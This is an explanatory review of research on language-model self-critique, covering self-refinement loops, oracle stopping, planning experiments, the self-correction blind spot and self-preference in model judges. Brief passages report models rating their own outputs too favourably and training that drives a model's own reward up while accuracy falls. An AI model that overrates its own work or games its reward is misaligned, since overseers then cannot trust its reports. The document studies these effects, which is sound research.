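# Learning self-critique from others' feedback, and what self-improvement can achieve without outside verification

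## What self-critique, introspection and verification mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from its weights, which are numbers set during training. In research on these models, self-critique is a model's written assessment of its own earlier output. Usually the model then uses the critique to revise its answer, or a training procedure uses the critique and the revision to change the weights. Self-critique is appealing partly because expert annotation is expensive, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, and because human graders may have little left to teach a model that approaches their own level.

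Whether self-critique can do this is an open question that depends on two others. One is whether a model that learns from a better-informed teacher's critiques can then criticise itself better without the teacher. The other is how far a model can improve when nothing outside it checks its work.

### The self-refinement loop

*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure as an algorithm. A model answers a task. The same model then receives the task and its answer, with an instruction to give feedback, and writes a critique. Next, it writes a revised answer from a prompt containing the task and the earlier answers and critiques. Critique and revision alternate until the model reaches a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or indicates in its critique that the answer needs no more work. In one example, the first answer is code that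 adds up the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The model writes in its critique that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which it then uses in the revision.

A critique contains a verdict, which accepts or rejects the answer, and usually an explanation of what is wrong. The distinction is useful because a model can reject a wrong answer for a mistaken reason, which leaves no correct explanation to guide the revision.

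Some experiments end the loop as soon as the answer key marks the current answer right. This is called oracle stopping, and it can make results look better than they would in ordinary use, where there is no key and a later round can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such set-ups as unrealistic in their survey of the early literature, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

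The loop can be used while the model is answering or during training. While the model is answering, its weights stay fixed, and any benefit ends with the task. During training, the model learns to imitate the loop's outputs or is rewarded according to the loop's verdicts, and its weights change. The same sentence of feedback, good or bad, can therefore redirect one answer or permanently change how the model answers afterwards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey around this difference.

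### Rewards, teachers and scores

Much current training for mathematics and programming uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem, an external verifier marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The verifier is a check that doesn't depend on the model's own opinion, such as an answer key, unit tests or a proof checker. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe two limits of RLVR. First, a single mark at the end covers hundreds of tokens, so it gives little indication of which step went wrong. Second, RLVR tends to concentrate probability on reasoning the model already produces instead of finding new reasoning. Moving probability towards answers the model already favours is called sharpening.

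Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher only computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which gives the student feedback on every token of its own text.

The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, and it can fall while pass@1 rises if training narrows the range of solutions a model tries. Small differences in either score may be noise. AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has only thirty questions, so one question moves the score by more than three points. Robert and Qader cite a spread of up to fifteen points between two random seeds.

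### Where outside information enters

Most of these methods are less independent than the word "self" suggests. Yang and colleagues explicitly allow teacher models and verifiers in their definition of self-improvement, as long as the loop runs without continuing human annotation. Any claim of self-improvement therefore raises the question of where information from outside the model entered the process.

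Outside verification may enter through an answer key used in training, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The finished model has no key to consult, but thousands of comparisons between its answers and a key have shaped its weights.

It may enter through a teacher with privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available in training but not at test time. The typical example is a reference solution, a known correct solution that the teacher can compare with the student's attempt. The teacher can be the same model as the student with the solution added to its prompt, since mistakes are easier to find when the solution is available. Robert and Qader warn that the student may learn to rely on information it will not have at test time.

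Tools can supply information at the time of use. A program runs the model's code and returns an error message, or a search engine returns a document. The result is reliable where a model's opinion might not be, but the model still has to interpret it, and Tayal and colleagues note that the model may trace an accurate error report to the wrong cause. In an experiment, if a model can use a search engine only when correcting itself, the improvement might come entirely from the search rather than the critique. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask for a first answer that makes the best use of everything available to the corrector.

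Written principles are a weaker source of outside information. In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, a model assesses its outputs against rules written by people. The rules contain human information about what counts as a good answer, but the model still judges whether a particular answer satisfies them.

Finally, the process may use no outside information at any stage. The model only criticises or scores its own answer, or takes a vote among several of its answers. Tayal and colleagues call the difficulty "circularity": a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the writer's errors, and when an error comes from missing knowledge, self-examination cannot supply it. The model's answers may still improve, because a model can be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. The generation-verification gap measures this as the improvement in a model's outputs after the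 model filters or reweights them using its own judgement. Training on such judgements risks collapse, the stage at which the model's own reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls.

These sources can be combined. In particular, a model may train with a privileged teacher and then work without any outside help. The first of the two questions is about this arrangement.

### Two senses of introspection

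In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ask whether learning from others' feedback could improve a model's ability to introspect. They use "introspect" broadly, to mean finding the flaws in one's own reasoning by examining it. In their experiment, the model writes feedback for itself based only on its past attempts, with no privileged information.

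Philosophers commonly use "introspection" more strictly, to mean reporting on one's own internal states by a means unavailable to outside observers. This advantage is called privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from expressions, remarks or measurements.

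Researchers disagree about how much of this to require of a language model. Comşa and Shanahan (2025) offer a "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) respond with a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, and the person correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because any bystander could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues instead require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of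 computation or less.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think introspection requires more than privileged access. They want evidence that the model represents its internal states as its own. A model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence draws on its internal states, but they don't count that as introspection.

Ordinary self-critique falls well short of these requirements. The model reads a written answer, and another model with the same transcript could in principle write the same critique. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with Song and colleagues that inferences from a model's own transcripts should not count as introspection. A model may therefore become much better at critiquing its own work without any gain in introspection in the strict sense, which only separate tests of privileged access could establish.

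### What one round of revision does to accuracy

A round of critique and revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the round. Let *f* be the share of right answers that the critique wrongly flags, and *d* the share of those that the revision then spoils. Let *t* be the share of wrong answers that the critique flags, and *r* the share of those that the revision repairs. If unflagged answers stand, then

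new accuracy = a − a·f·d + (1 − a)·t·r

The verdict determines *f* and *t*, and the revision determines *d* and *r*. Suppose a model answers 70% of 2,000 questions correctly, with f = 0.20, d = 0.50, t = 0.60 and r = 0.30. The critique flags 280 of the 1,400 right answers, and the revision spoils 140 of them. The critique also flags 360 of the 600 wrong answers, and the revision repairs 108 of them. Accuracy falls to 68.4%, even though the critic catches most errors and flags only one in five right answers. If *f* were 0.05 and the other rates stayed the same, the revision would spoil only 35 right answers and accuracy would rise to about 73.7%. Accuracy breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

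The model's starting accuracy matters as much as the critic. Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that a round helps only if the share of wrong answers repaired (t·r) exceeds the share of right answers spoiled (f·d) multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the starting accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. The improved critic in the example would lower a model's accuracy from 95% to about 93.5%.

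Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides real counts from 29 open-weight models, most of them well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics problems, also repaired 35.0% and did much more damage, spoiling 19.1%. Yet the larger model lost 1.1 points and the smaller gained 25.5, because the larger began at 89% and had few errors to repair, while the smaller began at 17.4%. (That is oddly low for this model and test, so some of its "repairs" may be answers that the first pass failed to finish or format properly.)

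Before-and-after totals don't show how many wrong answers a model repaired and how many right answers it spoiled. In a well-known 2024 result, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich points out that these totals fit anything from 8 spoiled answers and no repairs to 17 spoiled answers and 9 repairs, in which case GPT-4 would have repaired every answer it first got wrong.

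False alarms are prominent when researchers examine the steps within a round of self-correction. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the critique found a problem that did not exist. Critiques can also miss errors. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. It flagged so few problems, real or not, that its accuracy barely changed, from 74.8% to 75.0%.

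A model can detect an error and still fail to repair it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) isolates repair by telling the model whether its answer was wrong but not what the right answer is, which in effect sets *t* to 1 and *f* to 0. Compared with unaided self-reflection, GPT-4o gained 7.4 points from this and DeepSeek-R1 only 1.1. A repair rate near one third is not evidence of understanding, because the questions had four options and a model could reach that rate by dropping its first answer and guessing among the other three.

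Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches a fixed limit, t·r / (f·d + t·r), whatever its starting value, provided the rates stay the same from round to round and are the same for all questions. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for a single question. In the example, the first critic would lower the model's accuracy towards 64%, and the improved critic would raise it towards 88%. The 88% figure is probably too high, because errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to detect or repair. In the experiments of *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, which ran for up to five passes, the gain in information fell to almost nothing after the first revision.

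## Asking a model to correct its own answer

The simplest way to get a model to critique itself is to ask. A prompt tells the model to review its answer and try again, without any training. In 2023, two widely cited papers reported large improvements from loops of this kind. A third paper, from October of that year, traced part of the improvement to information that an ordinary user would not have.

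### The claims of 2023

Madaan and colleagues ran the SELF-REFINE loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 points. The gains were largest where quality is partly a matter of taste. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies. Madaan and colleagues also judged 150 pairs of replies blind themselves and found a smaller margin. They chose the revised reply 47.6% of the time and the first reply 19.7% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

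On school mathematics, having models critique and revise their own answers added nothing for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely noticing their errors, and write that gains exceed 5% once an outside source identifies the wrong answers. But in their results, that help raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.8 points, ChatGPT's by 1.4 and GPT-4's by 0.7. The models also had trouble repairing errors. ChatGPT had started with about a quarter of its answers wrong, and it corrected only about one in eighteen of those even after learning which they were.

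It is also unclear how much the content of the critique contributed. On a task of inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 on its first attempt, 48.0 after revising without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on specific criticism. Feedback mattered more when ChatGPT rewrote a review to reverse its sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

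*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to agents, which are models that act over many steps. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The program keeps up to three reflections and puts them in the prompt for the next attempt. A separate component decides whether an attempt has failed, and how to interpret the results depends heavily on what that component is.

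For household tasks in a text-based game, the agent could follow a hand-written rule to reflect if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than thirty actions. With this rule, it completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests, and the method reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, against 80% for GPT-4. For HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the answer key and reported to the agent whether it was right. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it retried only the questions it had failed.

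The reflections did help there. Shinn and colleagues' full method scored 8 points higher than a control that put the previous attempt back into the prompt without a reflection. The experiment could not show whether the agent would have stopped at the right time on its own.

### Accuracy without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. They call the version without the key intrinsic self-correction. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again using the review, for at most two rounds. They chose tests on which earlier work had reported large gains: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, this time without access to Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets,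 and the other models answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

| Model and test | First answer (%) | After round 1 | After round 2 | With oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
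| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Every score rose with oracle stopping, which ends revision once the answer matches the known correct one. Without it, every score had fallen by the end of the second round. GPT-4's correct answers on GSM8K dropped from 191 to 183 after the first round and to 178 after the second.

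The totals limit how often right answers can have become wrong. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA in one round, so it must have changed at least 49% of its right answers to wrong ones. Llama-2 must have done the same to at least 41% of its right answers on GSM8K over two rounds. GPT-3.5 was steadier on GSM8K, where it kept its first answer to 74.7% of the questions. It changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, for a net loss of 1.2 points, so at most about 13% of all its answers can have gone from right to wrong.

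Models did so badly on CommonSenseQA because its wrong options are usually somewhat plausible, and a request to find problems with an answer can push a model towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round with the default request to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify whether the answer was correct. With the latter prompt, GPT-4-Turbo fell by half a point, which is one question out of 200. The safest reading is that self-correction failed to help the stronger models. The evidence that it did serious harm comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and Llama-2.

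Huang and colleagues also attributed one reported gain from self-correction to an unclear first prompt. One of the SELF-REFINE tasks is to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original instruction did not clearly require all of them, and only the feedback prompt made the model look for missing ones. After self-correction, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, a later version of the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and the same self-correction procedure then lowered this to 75.1%.

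The number of model calls is another confounder. Two rounds of correction take five calls, which could instead be used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine reached 88.2%.

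### Why oracle stopping inflates results

With oracle stopping, the model keeps every right answer and revises only wrong ones, so accuracy cannot fall, however poor the critiques are. With two rounds of revision, a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right, yet the result is usually compared with that of a single attempt.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate on CommonSenseQA because each question has five options. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If it had written no critiques and instead made two different guesses among the four remaining options for each of those questions, it would have found the right answer half the time, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its measured accuracy was 89.7%, so guessing could account for about 12 of the 14 points gained.

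A model can't work through the options in this way when the answer is a number. But at the settings Huang and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a model's answers to the same question vary, so some retries would succeed by chance. When an oracle stops the retries at the first right answer, the score indicates whether the model can produce a right answer within a few attempts, but it isn't evidence that the model can recognise one.

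### Two planning studies with opposite conclusions

Planning problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can check a plan without knowing the solution. In Blocksworld, a hand must move stacked blocks into a given arrangement. Each action has preconditions, such as the hand being empty or the block having nothing on top of it. A checker follows the plan step by step to confirm that every precondition is met and that the plan reaches the goal. Stopping when the checker accepts a plan is legitimate because, unlike an answer key, the checker can be used outside the test.

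Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4 on a hundred problems in each of four domains, with up to fifteen rounds per problem. With self-critique, accuracy fell from 16% to 2% on graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes must have different colours, and from 5% to 3% on the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four numbers. When a sound verifier judged the answers instead of GPT-4, the best score in each of these two domains was 38%.

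*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite for models from October 2024. Both studies used Blocksworld with three to five blocks, as well as Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but gives the actions misleading or meaningless names.

| Study and domain | First plan (%) | Self-critique | Self-critique, five votes | Sound verifier |
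|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | – | 87 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The papers conflict less than their summaries suggest, because GPT-4 also improved on ordinary Blocksworld, by 15 points. A majority vote among fifteen of its plans reached only 42%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

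GPT-4's verdicts help explain why the results differed so much between domains. On Blocksworld it rejected 81% of wrong plans and 15% of right ones, which made it a useful but imperfect filter. On graph colouring it rejected 93% of wrong colourings and 96% of right ones. It was still 72% accurate overall because most proposed colourings were wrong, but its verdicts gave almost no information about which ones were right. The loop discarded right answers and ended on later, worse ones. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then rejected it.

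Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of feedback hardly matters, even when it is accurate. When they asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times without feedback and used a sound verifier to pick out a correct answer, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems, more than in any of the feedback conditions. Blocksworld is an exception, which their discussion doesn't address. There, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong, 72% with repeated sampling, and 87% when told the first faulty action.

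The change in results between the two studies was partly due to the model. With Bohnet and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve. But a newer model was not enough. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the earlier study's critique templates and problems in English, its accuracy rose from 20.3% to 29.7% with a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and from 18.5% to 19.2% with one that did not. With the step-by-step template and the problems stated in PDDL, a formal planning language, it rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

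The instructions for the critique made the largest difference. The full prompt contains the rules of the domain and instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them against the current state, and write out the state that follows. Following these steps in one trace, Gemini finds that the ninth action picks up a block that still has another on top of it. Bohnet and colleagues then used a harder set, with three to seven blocks, to test the prompt with parts removed. First plans on this set were right about 56% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79.5% with the full prompt, 74.4% without the rules, and 64.0% without the rules or the three-step instruction. A general request to verify the plan by reasoning it through raised it only to 57.5%.

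Worked examples of critiques mattered much less, with eight of them raising the result from 79.5% to 79.7%. Had they made a large difference, the claim that the method is intrinsic would be weaker, because an external plan checker had screened the examples for correct verdicts and the run behind the headline figure of 89.3% used them. Sampling five critiques and taking a vote helped more, adding about five points, but it used about fourteen model calls per problem instead of six. The starting prompt was also richer than in the earlier study, with sixteen solved planning problems.

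With these changes, the model critiqued a plan by simulating it instead of giving an opinion on it. Gemini very rarely rejected a correct plan, so its loop came close to one in which an oracle decides when to stop. Its remaining errors were mostly wrong plans that it accepted. On Mystery Blocksworld, the sound verifier gave no advantage over five votes, because the obstacle was producing a correct plan rather than recognising one.

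Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer first. For planning tasks with explicit rules, the reason is that checking a plan by simulation is a different and easier computation than finding one, so a second pass can perform a check that the first did not.

### When outside feedback helps

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2024 and concluded that self-correction by prompting alone had succeeded only on tasks exceptionally suited to it. On other tasks, self-correction needed reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

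*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example of external feedback. The model checks its answer with a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, and uses the result to critique and revise the answer. Huang and colleagues cite it to show that tools improve self-correction and that self-correction is weaker without them. Stechly and colleagues credit it with first noticing that a model's own critique can lower performance compared with sound verification. Programming suits external feedback best, because unit tests can reliably show whether code works and error messages can partly explain why it fails.

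Self-correction may also work better for style and safety than for reasoning. Huang and colleagues limit their negative result to reasoning and suggest that a model may be good at judging whether a reply is inappropriate even though it cannot find a flaw in its own argument. That would fit the SELF-REFINE results, where gains were large on dialogue and almost zero on mathematics.

### Models that revise while they reason

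The models in the 2023 experiments usually gave a short chain of thought and an answer. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, write a much longer chain of thought before answering, where they may recheck a step, go back and try another approach. Much of the revision that researchers used to request with a second prompt now happens before there is an answer to score.

This makes the 2023 findings a poor guide to whether current models can correct themselves at all. The findings about prompting still stand, because reasoning models usually learn to correct themselves through RLVR, which relies on an external verifier. A further round of correction may also achieve less, since the errors left in the final answer are those that survived the model's own checks. DeepSeek-R1's very small gain from learning that its answer was wrong is consistent with this.

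There is little direct evidence, and some of it comes from very small models. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, logic puzzles and the plausibility of statements about sport. When a model answered wrongly, they showed it the correct answer along with its own reasoning. The model then had to write a hint of one to three sentences that would have led it to the right answer, without giving that answer away, and try the question again with the hint.

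With hints, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. In a control that told the model only that its previous answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 2.45 points, with much of the gain on questions with few options. On a yes-or-no question, that message practically reveals the answer. The hints therefore seem to have added about two points. This estimate is rough because the control asked only for a final answer, while the hinted attempt included step-by-step reasoning.

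Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read a sample of 100 cases of similar difficulty and found that the long hints were mostly repetition, stray instructions or invented continuations of the problem.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that the test sets an upper limit, because a model that cannot explain its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. The test is generous in one respect, since only wrong answers are revised and no right answer can be lost. It is harsh in others. A model might see where it went wrong but fail to write a short, neutral hint that doesn't reveal the answer, and on its second attempt it is given the hint but not its original reasoning. The gain is also averaged over all questions, including those already answered correctly, so a model that starts at 90% cannot gain more than ten points. The output limit,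 between 256 and 2,048 tokens, is tight for models that reason at length. The result is good evidence that small models write poor hints for themselves, but weaker evidence that they cannot find their errors. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan do not extend it to the largest systems.

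## Errors a model sees in others' text but not in its own

A model may leave a mistake in its own answer because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it knows enough but never checks. Most self-correction experiments cannot distinguish these causes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate them by showing models the same mistake both as somebody else's and as their own.

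### One error in two places

Chat models read a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Tsui presents an identically worded error in two conditions. In one, the user's turn contains both a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's turn contains only the question, and the model's turn starts with the wrong answer, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

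A trial is a success if the model ends up at the correct answer. The size of the blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

or zero if the model never recovers in either case. On the easiest questions, such as 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's turn and 42.7% of those in its own, which gives a blind spot of 57.2%.

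The questions come in three sets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with an error that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solution. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with errors that language models actually made. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open models without long reasoning, and for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Open models, user's turn (%) | Open models, own turn | Own turn plus "Wait" | Sonnet 4, user's turn | Sonnet 4, own turn |
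|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 | 97.4 | 65.5 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 87.7 | 57.6 |

The blind spot averages 64.5% for the open models and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because it is a ratio, it can be large even for a model that corrects few errors in either its own text or the user's. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, where it corrects only 18% of the errors in the user's turn.

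### Is the ability present but not triggered?

Tsui concludes that the models can correct these errors but fail to activate the ability. The main evidence is that adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training or hint of where the error was. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a long chain of thought, using the same weights. It recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own turn without the long reasoning, 79.3% after "Wait", and 89.4% with the reasoning switched on.

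Training data are a plausible cause. In ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains no correction words, such as "Wait" or "However", while in two collections written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The blind spot is a ratio that compares accuracy on errors in the model's own turn with accuracy on errors in the user's turn, and part of the reduction came from the latter falling on two of the three tests. But accuracy on GSM8K-SC errors in the model's own turn also rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though over 98% of the training examples were not mathematical.

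The turn label also changes the model's internal activations. Tsui took the average difference between the activations under the two placements and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own turn. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in the direction of this difference, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

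This is good evidence that the models could have corrected the inserted errors, but it is less clear why they didn't. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, and if the message contains a question and a wrong answer, the obvious reply is a correction. After finishing an answer in its own turn, the model can simply stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary the text's label and position separately, and makes no claim about the effect of authorship itself.

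The prompt "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong, which is always true on this benchmark because it contains only wrong answers. In ordinary use, the prompt would lead the model to reconsider correct answers too, and this benchmark can't measure how many of those the model would change to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did change correct answers to wrong ones when Huang and colleagues asked it to find problems.

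The inserted errors also differ from the ones a model makes itself. A model that would have answered 1 + 1 correctly can easily see that 3 is wrong. But when a model gets a problem wrong, whatever caused the error may also keep the model from seeing it, whether the text is in its own turn or the user's. Tsui tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by moving each model's own uncorrected errors into the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

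Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors inserted in the user's turn, but from only 6.4% of its own errors on a collection of mathematics problems. Those problems were harder, which explains some of the difference, but without the two sources of olympiad-level problems, the model still recovered from only 12.5% of 64 errors. Tsui treats such figures as a lower bound on the errors a model had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be too high, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds without the model having found anything wrong with the first.

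Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same code as more correct when it appears in their own turn, most of all when they have just written it. Tests that use inserted errors may therefore understate how lenient a model is with itself, and they overstate how much it would catch if it read its own work as a stranger's.

### A proposed explanation from the growth of errors

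Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical account of the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing. For each step, a matrix describes how a small change in the state before the step alters the state after it. These matrices are multiplied together over the whole text, and the spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying the product repeatedly shrinks every disturbance towards zero. Otherwise, some disturbance persists or grows. They claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

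They also propose a condition for words like "Wait". Let κ be the size of the change that the word makes to the state, relative to the state itself plus the change. The word triggers correction, they argue, if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

In their comparison of four text models, the two trained by imitation had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. The two reasoning models had estimated ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. These results fit the theory, but the two kinds of model differ in many other ways that could also explain them.

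The condition for "Wait" has more serious problems. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ for the word at 0.243 and compare it with the threshold at ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But their theory predicts no blind spot at 0.95. Where it does predict one, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work, and they themselves call the threshold vacuous there. Their proof also seems to reverse the inequality, since it shows that the disturbance stays under control when κ is *below* the threshold but concludes that κ must exceed it. The reported figures are also inconsistent, as one table gives an uncorrected blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, whose separate rates average about 36%.

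The proof also differs from the experiment in a more basic way. It treats an outside error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in the model's state, whereas in Tsui's set-up both errors are fixed text and only the turn label differs. The theory doesn't explain why that label should matter, so tests of the theory do little to establish what causes the blind spot.

### Favouring one's own text, or failing to judge it

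A model could learn to catch every error in its own text that it would catch in others' text, and still miss errors that it can't see in anyone's. Research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly, helps show how many errors would remain.

In 2024, as *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) recounts, Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models of the time could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that the bias was stronger where recognition was stronger. Later studies counted only cases in which the model's own answer was the worse of the two, so that a model would not look biased for correctly preferring its own better answer.

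Another possible explanation is that a judge that got a problem wrong can't tell which answer is right, and chooses its own wrong answer only for that reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one, then measured this again with its answer replaced by another model's equally poor one. They counted only the difference between the two likelihoods as self-preference.

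When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance, so the 33.5% is not evidence of bias toward its own answers.

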